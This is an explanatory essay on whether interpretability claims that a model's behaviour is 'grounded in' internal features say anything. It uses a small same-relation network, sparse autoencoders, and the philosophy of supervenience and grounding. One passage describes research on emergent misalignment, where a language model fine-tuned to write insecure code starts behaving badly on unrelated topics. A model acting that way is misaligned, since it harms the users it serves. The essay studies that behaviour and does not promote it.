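# Are claims that a model's behaviour is grounded in internal features informative?

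## The claim and its parts: features, behaviour and the link between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts and processes responsible. A neural network learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so at first nobody knows how it gets from an input to an output. Researchers in this field often claim that something a network does, such as refusing a harmful request, comes from certain features inside it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the aim of much recent work as "grounding model behaviour in internal structure". (This use of "grounding" is unrelated to the older problem of how words get connected to things in the world.) How informative such a claim is depends on what its author means by a feature and by the behaviour,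 and above all on what link the author is claiming between them.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list for the layer after it. These numbers are called activations, and the units that hold them are called neurons. A neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the numbers coming in, usually passed through a simple function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A large language model has the same basic structure, with thousands of activations per layer for each word or piece of a word. It also has attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

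*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a neural network small enough to work through by hand. Given two pairs of objects, the network has to determine whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. Psychologists use this task to test abstract thinking in infants and animals. The correct answer for two diamonds and two smiling faces is "yes", because the objects in each pair are the same. The answer is also "yes" for a diamond with a circle and a smile with a frown, because the objects in each pair differ.

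Each object in the network is a 0 or a 1. The inputs x1 and x2 form the first pair, and x3 and x4 form the second. The first layer has four neurons (h1 to h4), the second layer has four (g1 to g4), and there is one output, y. The weights are the multipliers in the middle column, and any input not shown has a weight of 0.

| Unit | Calculation | What it comes to |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1 if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, otherwise 0 |
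| h2 | ReLU(x2 − x1) | 1 if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, otherwise 0 |
| h3 | ReLU(x3 − x4) | 1 if x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, otherwise 0 |
| h4 | ReLU(x4 − x3) | 1 if x3 = 0 and x4 = 1, otherwise 0 |
| g1 | ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) | 1 if only the first pair differs |
| g2 | ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2) | 1 if only the second pair differs |
| g3 | ReLU(h1 + h2) | 1 if the first pair differs |
| g4 | ReLU(h3 + h4) | 1 if the second pair differs |
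| y | g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4 | "yes" if at most 0, otherwise "no" |

(Geiger and colleagues put y through ReLU as well. That turns negative totals into 0 and changes no answer.)

For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs differ. In the first layer, h1 and h4 are 1 and the other two are 0. In the second layer, g1 and g2 are 0 because the two differences cancel, while g3 and g4 are 1. The output is 0 + 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, so the answer is "yes". For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not. Only h4 is active in the first layer, and it makes g2 and g4 equal to 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is just above 0, so the answer is "no". If d1 = |x1 − x2| and d2 = |x3 − x4|, the network's output is |d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2). It classifies all sixteen possible inputs correctly, eight as "yes" and eight as "no".

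Anyone who looks up the original matrix may find the last two output weights without their minus signs. They cannot be positive, because with +0.99 the input (1, 0, 0, 1) would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "no" to all four inputs on which both pairs differ. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes the minus signs in its formula for the larger network from which this one derives. In that network each object is a pair of decimal numbers, so two mismatched pairs can differ by different amounts, and |d1 − d2| can be above 0 when the answer should be "yes". The last two terms correct this by subtracting most of d1 + d2. With inputs of 0 and 1 the problem never arises, so the weights on g3 and g4 could be 0.

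### Ablation, patching and steering

Observing activations shows which ones correlate with which outputs. To find out whether an activation affects the output, researchers intervene by setting a neuron's activation by hand and letting the rest of the network run as usual. The set value replaces the one the neuron would have computed, so earlier parts of the network can't affect it, but later parts still take it as input.

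Ablation removes a feature's contribution, typically by setting it to 0 or to its average over many inputs. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), h4 is the only active first-layer neuron. If h4 is set to 0, the second layer receives only zeros, y becomes 0, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

Patching needs two inputs, a source and a base. The researcher runs the network on the source and records some activations, then runs it on the base and overwrites the same activations with the recorded ones. Suppose the base is (1, 0, 0, 1), for which the network answers "yes", and the source is (0, 0, 0, 0). Copying h1 and h2 from source to base gives the rest of the network the values for a matched first pair. The values for the second pair still indicate a mismatch, so y is 0.01 and the answer changes to "no". Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and point out that it only inserts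 values that the network reaches on some actual input.

Steering pushes a feature up or down by an amount the researcher picks. On (1, 1, 0, 1), adding s to h1 changes the output to (1 − s) − 0.99(1 + s), or 0.01 − 1.99s. Setting s to 0.01 is enough to flip the answer. But on inputs of 0 and 1, h1 is always exactly 0 or 1, so the network never reaches a value of 0.01 on its own. In a language model, the researcher usually pushes a whole pattern of neurons at once, by adding a multiple αv of a fixed list of numbers v to a layer's activations, and watches how the output shifts as α grows.

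### What researchers call a feature

Joshi and colleagues find four kinds of thing called "features" in this literature. In the oldest usage, a feature is a single neuron, such as h4. This would be the most convenient definition if each neuron responded to only one thing, but researchers kept finding neurons that are active for several unrelated things.

That is one reason to consider directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and its strength on an input is the corresponding weighted sum of their activations. In the small network, the sum h3 + h4 tracks whether the second pair differs, while h3 and h4 each cover only one of the two ways it can differ. The direction that gives weight 0 to h1 and h2 and weight 1 to h3 and h4 is therefore a more natural candidate for a "second pair differs" feature than any neuron in the layer.

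Directions need not line up neatly, and there may be more useful ones than there are neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks pack in more features than they have room for by letting the directions overlap a little. Researchers try to unpack them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. An encoder turns the original list of activations a into a list z, usually a good deal longer, in which most entries are 0. A decoder then rebuilds the original as a sum of stored directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. In the version that Joshi and colleagues set out, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

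‖a − â‖² + λ·Σ|z_k|

Here â is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which uses an SAE to keep unwanted behaviour from emerging in training, describes the stored directions as "a learned dictionary of feature directions". Most current papers use "feature" to mean an element of such a dictionary. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which its entry in z is high and trying to say what those texts share.

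The remaining usage comes from work on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, together with the connections among them, that carries out some task. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the language model GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found a set of attention heads that handle the names. In this usage, a feature can be any node in a circuit, whether a neuron, an attention head or a dictionary element. A circuit for the small network could have h1 and h2 together as one node, h3 and h4 as another, and arrows from both to the output.

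These are quite different objects, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, counts the lack of a satisfying definition among the field's difficulties. What they share, as Joshi and colleagues observe, is that all of them are internal units on which a researcher can intervene. That is enough to work with: a feature, in what follows, is any unit inside a network that researchers can measure and change. (Which units are the right ones is a separate dispute.)

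The definition is meant to rule out another ambiguity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. The two are easy to confuse because people name the vehicle after its content, as in "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". Whether an internal unit represents what its label names is a substantive question that the label should not settle.

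### The form of the claim

With these pieces in hand, one can write out in full what a claim about features and behaviour says, or ought to say:

*Features F stand in relation R to behaviour B, over inputs D, compared with some alternative.*

Authors rarely state every part of the claim, though each part matters. The behaviour B is a pattern of outputs, such as the small network answering "yes" when the relations agree, or a language model refusing a certain share of harmful requests. Whether the claim is true can depend on the set of inputs D. Ablating h4 changes the answer on four of the sixteen inputs, those with x3 = 0 and x4 = 1. On the other twelve, h4 is already 0, so ablating it changes nothing. h4 would therefore seem to control the answer completely if tested only on those four inputs, and to have no effect if tested only on the other twelve.

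A claim that certain features drive a model's behaviour implies that they explain it better than some alternative. If pushing a layer along some direction changes the behaviour, any push of that size may have done the same. For this reason, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes matched random controls alongside its interventions on the features of interest. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a language model given extra training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also starts behaving badly on unrelated topics.

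Most of the difficulty is in R, the link between features and behaviour. Authors express it with many verbs, such as "determines", "mediates", "controls", "underlies" and "computes". An earlier paper on the same phenomenon is titled *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and the 2026 paper summarises that line of work in similar terms, describing single features that "control the behavior in both directions". In a 2024 evaluation of SAEs that Joshi and colleagues quote, Chaudhary and Geiger write of "features that mediate knowledge". Joshi and colleagues give "a circuit computes a function" as a typical claim.

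These verbs are not interchangeable, even in a network with eight hidden neurons. Neuron h4 mediates the effect of x4 on the answer for some inputs. When x3 is 0, changing x4 from 0 to 1 changes the answer through h4. But h4 does not compute whether the second pair differs, because that takes both h3 and h4.

Authors do not often say which relation they mean. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that in eight of them the abstract only implied a causal claim. The other two made one explicitly but did not state the basis on which the evidence would support it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common this is, though the sample includes some of the most influential work in the field. A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggests that the wording is hard to interpret even for a careful reader. They had seven language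 models sort 186 claims from 50 papers according to whether the wording states a mere association, the effect of an intervention, or something stronger about the mechanism itself. All seven had the same instructions, which for instance put "mediates" in the middle group and "controls", "computes" and "underlies" in the strongest, yet they agreed unanimously on only about a third of the claims. Language models are an imperfect stand-in for human readers, and unanimity among seven is a demanding standard, but one would expect more agreement if the verbs had settled meanings.

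### What makes a claim informative

Here, a claim is informative if it rules out something that could have been true. "The network's answer depends on what goes on inside it" rules out nothing of interest, since any network computes its output from its input through its internal steps. "Ablating h4 changes the answer on exactly four inputs" rules out a great deal, because with many other weights, ablating h4 would change the answer on every input or on none.

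What "could have been true" depends on what someone already knows, however. For someone who knows every weight of the small network, every fact about its answers already follows, so no claim can rule out anything further. The useful standard is someone who knows how the network is laid out but has not yet seen the weights. Researchers working on a language model are in roughly that position. They have the weights, but they cannot tell from billions of numbers what the model will do under an intervention until they try it.

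A false claim can still be informative, since it can rule out many possibilities, even though the actual one is among them. An unclear verb, by contrast, leaves open which possibilities a claim excludes. For example, the claim that the neuron g3 controls the answer is true or false depending on what "controls" means. g3 is active whenever the first pair differs, and it feeds directly into the output. If the claim means that the answer depends on what g3 normally contributes, it is false, because setting g3 to 0 on any of the sixteen inputs leaves the answer the same. If it means that changing g3 can change the answer, it is true. On (1, 1, 0, 1), patching in the value 1 from an input whose first pair differs moves the output from 0.01 to −0.98, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

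## Determination: when fixing the features fixes the behaviour

The weakest thing that "controls" or "grounded in" could mean is that once the features have their values, the behaviour has no room left to vary. Let F(x) be the values that features F take on an input x, and let B(x) be what the network does on that input. F determines B over a set of inputs D if there is some function g such that

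B(x) = g(F(x)) for every x in D.

Such a g exists exactly when no two inputs in D have the same feature values but different behaviour. If g exists, inputs with the same feature values must produce the same behaviour, because g gives one output for each value of F. Conversely, if there is no such pair of inputs, we can build g as a look-up table that lists the behaviour for each value of F, though the table need not resemble anything the network does.

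Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supervenience* (2005), introduce it with a forged El Greco that matches the original molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because those can't differ unless the molecules do, but it need not have the same price. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* calls supervenience and determination "two sides of the same coin". Behaviour supervenes on features exactly when the features determine the behaviour.

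The claim's strength depends on which possibilities "can" covers. If the weights of the same-relation network are held fixed, h1 to h4 determine the answer, but if the later weights may vary, the same four activations can occur with either answer. *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* discusses a parallel case, in which a function holds within each possible world but changes from one world to the next. For example, whether someone is the tallest person in the world is a function of their height, but which heights qualify depends on who else is there. A network's weights correspond to the world in this example, so a determination claim about a trained model may stop being true after further training.

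### Why determination comes cheap

A network without randomness is a chain of functions, one for each layer. The layers after any given point take only the activations at that point as input, so those activations fix the output. This is true for any weights, including randomly chosen ones.

It does require that no information goes round the layer. In a language model, a good deal of information goes round any single attention head, because the head only adds its output to a running total that later layers read. One head's output therefore doesn't generally fix what the model does, but the running total at every position in the text does. (Strictly, it fixes the probability of each possible next piece of text. If the software then draws one at random, the draw is a further input.)

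In the same-relation network, the four inputs together determine the answer. So do the first-layer activations, the second-layer activations, and the pair d1 and d2. Someone who locates the source of the network's behaviour in the first layer therefore doesn't disagree with someone who locates it in the second, if both mean only that the layer's activations determine the answer.

The claim about d1 and d2 does not depend on how this network works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives the task as the formula (x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4), for a version in which each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Under this formula, the correct answer depends only on whether x1 matches x2 and whether x3 matches x4. These two facts therefore fix the answer of every network that gets every input right.

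Determination also does not favour one way of dividing a layer into features over another, because any reversible re-description of a determining set of features is also a determining set. In an example from *Causal Abstraction*, a small model computes whether two bits are both 1, but first rotates the pair by 20 degrees, so that neither intermediate value corresponds to a single bit. Together the two values still encode both bits, so they still fix the output.

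Any feature trivially determines behaviour that never varies. On the eight inputs for which the answer is "yes", every neuron in the network fixes the answer, because no two of those inputs have different answers. The entry on supervenience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example from arithmetic, in which the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt. Likewise, if a researcher tests a model only on prompts that it refuses, every neuron determines refusal on those prompts.

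### Backwards, sideways and padded

The definition of determination does not require that the behaviour come from the features, although most people who say that features determine behaviour mean that it does. If the network's answer is "yes", the first pair is like the second, and if it is "no", the first pair is unlike it. The answer and d2, which records whether the second pair matches, therefore fix d1, even though the network computes d1 before it has an answer. Nolan gives another example in *Grounding, Explanation and the Tasks of Metaphysics*. If the laws of nature are deterministic in both directions of time, the past supervenes on the present, the future and the laws, but nobody would conclude that velociraptors derive their existence from present and future things.

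One thing can also determine another because the two share a source. In the second layer, g3 equals d1 and g4 equals d2, so these two neurons alone fix the answer, which is "yes" exactly when they are equal. Yet their output weights could be 0 without changing any answer. Their values predict the answer perfectly because they come from the same first layer as g1 and g2, the neurons that make the difference to the answer. *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* lists three ways in which A can be a function of B without depending on B: A and B are identical, B depends on A, or A and B share a source.

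A set of features that fixes the answer can also be padded with unnecessary ones. If d1 and d2 fix the answer, so do d1, d2 and h1, or d1, d2 and a neuron with no connection to the output. Kovacs describes the general rule in *Grounding and modality*, which is that adding any fact to a supervenience base gives another supervenience base. A large set of features can therefore determine a language model's refusals even if most of the set has nothing to do with refusal.

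### When determination is informative

Some determination claims are still informative. For the same-relation network, we can count what each claim rules out. Each of the sixteen inputs could get a "yes" or a "no", which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 conceivable patterns of answers. (A network with this layout can't produce all of them, because it has no constant terms and so always gives 0, which counts as "yes", on (0, 0, 0, 0).) If a quantity with k distinct values fixes the answer, only 2ᵏ patterns remain.

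| What fixes the answer | Distinct values over the sixteen inputs | Patterns of answers left open |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| h1 to h4 | 9 | 512 |
| g1 to g4 | 4 | 16 |
| d1 and d2 | 4 | 16 |

The claim about d1 and d2 rules out, for instance, every network that treats two matching 1s differently from two matching 0s. In the rows for h1 to h4 and g1 to g4, someone who has not seen the weights learns nothing from being told that the first layer fixes the answer, since that is true whatever the first layer computes. The drop from 65,536 to 512 depends on knowing which inputs activate each neuron. For the same reason, a claim about a language model is more informative when it specifies what the features respond to.

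A small set of features is usually a sign that the claim is informative, but it is not enough. The strength of the single direction h1 + 2·h2 + 3·h3 + 6·h4 is a different whole number from 0 to 8 for each of the nine first-layer states, so this one feature fixes the answer on all sixteen inputs. The function g from strength to answer is "yes" at 0, 4, 5, 7 and 8 and "no" at 1, 2, 3 and 6. Almost any four weights picked at random would also fix the answer, each set with its own table for g. Few directions allow a rule as short as the one for h1 + h2 − h3 − h4, where the answer is "yes" when the strength is 0 and "no" otherwise.

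This problem arises more easily in a large model. If a neuron's activation, recorded to enough decimal places, never repeats across a thousand test prompts, then that neuron determines everything the model did on those prompts, because a look-up table can match each activation to the model's behaviour. The table would be useless on the next prompt. It therefore matters to limit g in advance, say to a threshold or a weighted sum, and to check it on inputs that were not used to choose it.

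As with the ablation of h4, the result depends on D. The other three first-layer neurons fix the answer on the twelve inputs for which h4 is inactive but not across all sixteen, so an incomplete set of features can look complete on a narrow test set.

A determination claim is most useful when someone denies it. Suppose one researcher holds that a model's refusals depend only on how harmful the model represents a request as being, and another holds that the request's politeness matters too. If two prompts had the same value on the harmfulness feature but the model refused one and answered the other, the first researcher would be wrong. Nolan defends supervenience in philosophy on similar grounds, as a concept that helps in navigating between options, because theories that accept it for some subject tend to differ markedly from theories that don't, even before anyone asks what explains it.

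People describe some behaviours in ways that depend on facts outside the model, so its features alone don't determine them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the ink on a banknote fixes its printed shapes but not whether it is a real dollar, which depends on who printed it. Similarly, a model's features don't determine whether its answer is true. The same activations can produce the same sentence about who holds an office before and after an election that turns the sentence from true to false.

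### Approximate determination

In a large model, a small set of features will rarely fix the behaviour without exception, so one needs a measure of how close it comes. One option is the uncertainty about B that remains for someone who knows F:

H(B | F) = −Σ p(f, b)·log₂ p(b | f)

Here p(f, b) is how often the feature values f and the behaviour b occur together, and p(b | f) is how often b occurs among inputs with feature values f. The result is in bits, and 0 means that F determines B on all inputs that actually occur. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the uncertainty about the same-relation network's answer starts at 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit if we know only d1 or only d2, and falls to 0 if we know both. A researcher who scored features one at a time would therefore discard both.

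The neurons h1, h2 and h3 fall in between. When h3 is active, as it is on a quarter of the inputs, the second pair must differ, so the answer is determined. On the rest, the second pair matches two times out of three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average over all inputs is about 0.69 bits.

The other option is to measure how much of the behaviour can be recovered from F. The best guess from h1, h2 and h3 is right on twelve of the sixteen inputs, while guessing without any features would get eight. The three neurons therefore close half the gap between chance and perfect accuracy, although they remove less than a third of the uncertainty. Both figures are correct, so the claim that "F accounts for half of the behaviour" is incomplete unless it names the measure.

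*Causal Abstraction* sets out the choices behind any such score, for the stricter task of measuring how well one causal model approximates another. They are how to compare two outcomes, which probability distribution to use over the cases, and which statistic to report, such as the average. The paper credits Beckers and colleagues with an alternative that uses the largest discrepancy instead of an average. This choice matters if the exceptions are rare but serious. The guess from h1, h2 and h3 does well on average but is always wrong when x3 = 0 and x4 = 1.

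"Recover" is also ambiguous, because either a separate predictor or the network itself could produce the answer from g3 and g4. Using a separate predictor tests whether g3 and g4 determine the answer, and it gets all sixteen answers right. With g1 and g2 set to 0, the network itself outputs "yes" every time and gets eight right. This second test measures what the network does with those neurons, which is already a question about causes.

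### Whether supervenience explains anything

Jaegwon Kim, once a champion of supervenience, came to think that it isn't explanatory. In a 1988 passage quoted in Kovacs's *The myth of the myth of supervenience*, Kim calls it a "surface" relation, a pattern of properties varying together that suggests some dependency accounts for it. His standard example is pain. According to Metapsychology's review of his 1998 book, *Mind in a Physical World*, supervenience means that there is no mental difference without a physical one, but it doesn't explain why the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) goes with pain and not with tickling or itching.

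In *Précis of Mind in a Physical World*, Kim (2002) describes a better approach, which is to define the property by its causal role, find what fills that role, and explain how it does so. For the same-relation network, this would mean specifying what a "second pair differs" signal has to do, finding that h3 + h4 does it, and using the weights to show how.

Terence Horgan also argued in 1993 that supervenience itself needs explaining. Calling an unexplained link between moral and physical facts "supervenience", for example, seems only to name a mystery. McLaughlin and Bennett note that supervenience with an explanation is called "superdupervenience", and that the explanation is sometimes easy. For example, a law of physics explains why metals can't differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity.

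In a neural network, Horgan's demand is easy to meet for a whole layer, since the chain of functions explains why the layer fixes the output. The demand matters more for a handful of features, because the same determination claim can then hold for different reasons. Two researchers might agree that g3 and g4 fix the answer when only one of them is right about why. One might think the network computes the answer from these features, and the other that the features merely share a source with the neurons the network uses.

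Kovacs thinks that philosophers have been too quick to call supervenience non-explanatory. He argues that each version of the charge either does not apply to supervenience or also applies to relations that everyone accepts as explanatory. One version is that explanation runs in only one direction and excludes irrelevant facts, while supervenience can hold in both directions and allows irrelevant facts. Kovacs answers that we can add those conditions. A fact *properly* supervenes on a set of others if it supervenes on them, they do not supervene on it, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. This also weakens the complaint that supervenience cannot distinguish between facts that always hold together. Adding "2 + 2 = 4" to the set does not change when all its members hold, but the larger set fails the test because it contains an unnecessary fact.

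Another version of the objection is that supervenience does not guarantee an explanation. Kovacs replies that causation doesn't either. The gravity of Mars had some causal influence on Rasputin's death, but it is no part of why he died. A further objection is that some deeper relation always provides the explanation. Kovacs answers that philosophers routinely explain realisation (the relation between, say, pain and the brain state that plays its role) in terms of causal powers or parts and wholes, without concluding that realisation explains nothing. He gives the same reply to the refined objection that supervenience gets all its explanatory value from deeper relations, since on the readings he considers, the same may be true of realisation or grounding. He does not claim that supervenience explains. He concludes that nobody has found a principled line separating it from causation, grounding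 and realisation.

That seems right about the slogan, but it does little to help someone who wants to get from "F determines B" to "F explains B". In the same-relation network, the added conditions exclude padding but not the backwards case, in which the answer and d2 together fix d1, d1 does not fix both of them, and neither alone is enough to fix d1. Requiring features to come earlier in the network than what they determine would remove the backwards case but still let in g3 and g4, which come before the output, jointly fix the answer and are both needed to fix it. The obvious next condition is that changing the features would change the answer in the right way, but adding it makes the claim causal. Kovacs can fairly say that causes don't always explain their effects either, but a causal claim at least specifies the direction of influence, which a determination claim leaves open.

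Kim's verdict is nonetheless too sweeping, because determination by d1 and d2 is enough to answer some questions. For example, it explains why the network gives the same answer to (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which differ in every position. Both pairs are mismatched in each input, and the answer depends on nothing else about the input. It is harder to explain why the network outputs "no" for (1, 1, 0, 1), because a full explanation has to trace the mismatch in the second pair from h4 through g2 to the output.

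## Grounding: what a general "in virtue of" adds

Neurons g3 and g4 determine the same-relation network's answer, but nobody who had seen the weights would say that the network answers as it does because of them. Determination does not capture this "because". Kit Fine, Gideon Rosen and Jonathan Schaffer, whose papers from around 2010 made the relation a central topic in metaphysics, call it grounding. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* gives the example of truck drivers who refuse to work and picket their workplace. Their actions explain why there is a strike but do not cause it. A causal explanation would cite earlier events, such as how their employer allotted payroll deductions and benefits.

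The same-relation network has examples too. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), h4 is active and h3 is not. The fact that at least one of the two is active holds in virtue of h4's being active. Nothing further has to happen for this fact to hold, so h4's being active does not cause it.

Many claims about features don't fit this mould. An activation in an early layer produces the output through a series of later steps, and most philosophers would call that causation. But "grounding" can be used more widely. Berker (2018) explains in *The Unity of Grounding* that Fine also recognises "natural" grounding, as when a particle accelerates because a net force acts on it. And the network's overall tendency to answer "yes" on eight inputs and "no" on the other eight is a disposition, not an event that its activations cause. The network has this disposition in virtue of its weights, much as a sphere is disposed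 to roll in virtue of its shape. It seems fairest to read "grounded in" broadly enough to cover all of these cases.

### Full and partial grounds

Several facts can ground another jointly. On (1, 1, 0, 1), the neurons g1 to g4 contribute 0, 1, 0 and −0.99 to the output, and the output is 0.01 in virtue of those four contributions taken together. The four are a full ground. Any one of them alone is only a partial ground. Berker gives the standard definition, which comes from Rosen: some facts partially ground p if they belong to a set of facts that fully grounds p. (Full grounds therefore count as partial grounds too.)

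In *Grounding-Mechanical Explanation*, Trogdon says that a molecule's being DNA only partially grounds its being a gene. A gene is whatever plays a certain causal role, and whether the molecule plays that role also depends on the chemical system around it. Similarly, the activity of h4 registers a mismatch in the second pair only because later neurons give it weight.

Claims that a single feature grounds a language model's behaviour are nearly always claims of partial grounding, whether or not they are labelled that way. Such a claim is weak unless it comes with a list of the other grounds, because it implies only that some sufficient set of facts includes the one about this feature.

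### Repairs to determination

The theory also has a logic, but it is disputed. Kortabarria (2022), in *A Defense on the Usefulness of ‘Big-G’ Grounding*, lists the properties philosophers usually ascribe to grounding and notes published counterexamples to nearly all of them. Several of these properties address complaints about determination.

One complaint was that determination can run backwards, since the network's answer and d2 together fix d1. Philosophers usually take grounding to be asymmetric, meaning that if A grounds B, B does not ground A. If d1 and d2 fully ground the answer, then d1 partially grounds it. It follows by asymmetry, which Berker applies to partial grounds, that the answer does not even partially ground d1. Asymmetry therefore rules out accepting both directions, but it does not settle which is right.

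Another complaint was about padding with irrelevant features. Grounding is non-monotonic, meaning that adding something irrelevant to a ground can stop it from being a ground. For example, the fact that h4 is active grounds the fact that h3 or h4 is active, but the fact that h4 is active and h1 is inactive does not, because h1 is irrelevant to whether h3 or h4 is active. Other additions still leave a ground. On (1, 0, 0, 1), the mismatch in the first pair grounds the fact that at least one pair differs, and on the usual view the two mismatches together also ground it.

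Unlike determination, grounding can also distinguish a set of features from a reversible re-description of it. Grounding is hyperintensional, meaning that two facts that always hold together can still differ in what they ground. For example, the strength of the direction h1 + 2·h2 + 3·h3 + 6·h4 is 6 on exactly those inputs where h4 is the only active neuron in its layer. Either fact is enough to determine the answer "no", but a theorist of grounding can hold that the network answers "no" in virtue of h4's activity and not the direction's strength, since the network never computes that sum. Kortabarria knows of no explicit challenge to hyperintensionality or to non-monotonicity, which makes these two the safest of the repairs. But hyperintensionality only allows descriptions to differ in what they ground, so someone still has to show which description is the right one.

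The two researchers' claims remain compatible if grounding is transitive. If the first layer grounds the second and the second grounds the answer, then the first layer also grounds the answer, so the answer is grounded in both layers. To disagree, the researchers would have to say which layer is the immediate ground.

Schaffer questions transitivity with the example of a metal ball that is a perfect sphere except for one dent. The dent partly grounds the ball's exact shape, and the exact shape grounds its being more or less spherical, but the dent is not part of why the ball is more or less spherical. Berker does not find the example convincing, but the network contains a very similar case. On (1, 1, 0, 1), g4's contribution of −0.99 partly grounds the output's being exactly 0.01. The output's being 0.01 grounds the answer "no", the answer for any output above 0. Yet g4's contribution moves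 the output towards "yes". So either transitivity has exceptions, or g4's contribution partly grounds an answer that it works against. Both options are awkward for anyone who reads "F partly grounds the behaviour" as "F helps to produce the behaviour".

None of these properties excludes g3 and g4, which also pass Kovacs's test for proper supervenience. The further requirement that grounds explain what they ground does exclude them, along with a neuron that "determines" refusal only because the model refused every prompt in the test. But applying this requirement to g3 and g4 takes prior knowledge that g1 and g2 make the difference to the answer, so the word "grounded" can be used to report that finding but doesn't help us reach it.

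### Wilson's objection

Jessica Wilson's *No Work for a Theory of Grounding* (2014) contains a much-discussed argument that the general relation is useless. Wilson accepts that some things depend on others, but she thinks metaphysicians already had good names for the ways they do. Her list includes identity, functional realisation (filling a role), the relation of part to whole, set membership, and the relation of a specific property to a more general one, such as crimson to red. She calls these "small-g" grounding relations and argues against "big-G" Grounding, the single relation supposed to underlie them.

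Wilson begins by arguing that a bare grounding claim settles little. deRosset (2018), in *Are Skeptical Doubts about Ground Warranted?*, illustrates the point with Joe, who is amused in virtue of being in a certain neural state. It does not follow, at least by logic alone, that there is such a thing as Joe's amusement, that it is reducible to the neural state, or that it has causal powers the neural state lacks. Philosophers with opposite views on all of this could accept the claim about Joe. Wilson thinks we need answers to these questions, because without them we lack "even basic illumination" about how one thing depends on the other.

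The answers come from the specific relations. If Joe's amusement is identical to his neural state, it is reducible to that state and has no powers of its own. If the neural state only realises the amusement, a creature with a different brain might be amused without being in that state. Wilson argues that once we know the specific relation, the general claim adds nothing, and we have no reason to believe in a general relation.

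Wilson rejects two reasons that might remain for positing a general grounding relation. The first is that the specific relations don't fix a direction. Knowing that some parts compose a desk does not tell us whether the desk exists because of the parts or the parts because of the desk. Wilson agrees that something must fix the direction, but thinks it is enough to take some things as fundamental, without defining "fundamental" in terms of grounding. The second reason is that the specific relations seem to have something in common. Wilson finds them too varied, and adds that a resemblance among them would not show that a further relation underlies them.

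A claim that a language model's honesty is grounded in feature F is compatible with at least five different links between the two.

| If the link is | then |
|---|---|
| Identity | honesty is an internal state, and that state is F's being active |
| Functional realisation | F plays the honesty role in this model, and a different feature could play it in another |
| Specific to general | F's activity is one way of being honest, as crimson is one way of being red, and the model may have others |
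| Part to whole | F is one component of whatever makes up the model's honesty |
| Causation | F brings about honest answers, and something else could block the effect |

Many interpretability researchers would mean causation, which is not among Wilson's small-g relations. The meaning of "honesty" also changes from row to row. Honesty has to be an internal state for identity to be possible, whereas an author who means causation is probably thinking of honesty as a pattern of outputs.

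The choice matters to anyone who acts on the report. A developer checking a second model for honesty, for example, might look for a counterpart of F. If F is identical to honesty, a model without F is not honest, but if F only realises honesty, the second model could be honest without anything like F. The report also leaves open whether F is a full or a partial ground. It doesn't settle whether the model's honesty has effects of its own, such as making the model more likely to admit a mistake later, or whether F accounts for all of those effects.

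### Whether the objection proves too much

deRosset sorts scepticism about grounding by what it would have to establish. "Hard eliminativism" is the view that no claim of the form "this holds in virtue of that" is true. According to "soft eliminativism", even if some are true, the notion is unfit for building theories. A "revolutionary reductionist" thinks that even if the claims are true and useful, other terms would do the same work better. Some sceptics argue directly, by objecting that the notion is unintelligible or that nobody can assess claims about it. deRosset answers that some cases are very easy to assess. If it is sunny, it is sunny or snowy in virtue of being sunny, and plainly not the other way round.

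Indirect sceptics can accept such cases. They argue that grounding is not a single phenomenon, or that claims about it are uninformative, and Wilson argues both. A claim can be uninformative and still true, so the second objection could at most support soft eliminativism or revolutionary reductionism. deRosset doubts that it supports even these. The fact that a body has one unit of negative charge doesn't logically entail much of physical interest either. It is interesting because a theory connects charge with force, energy and voltage, and philosophers could develop a theory that connects grounding with existence, reduction and causal powers.

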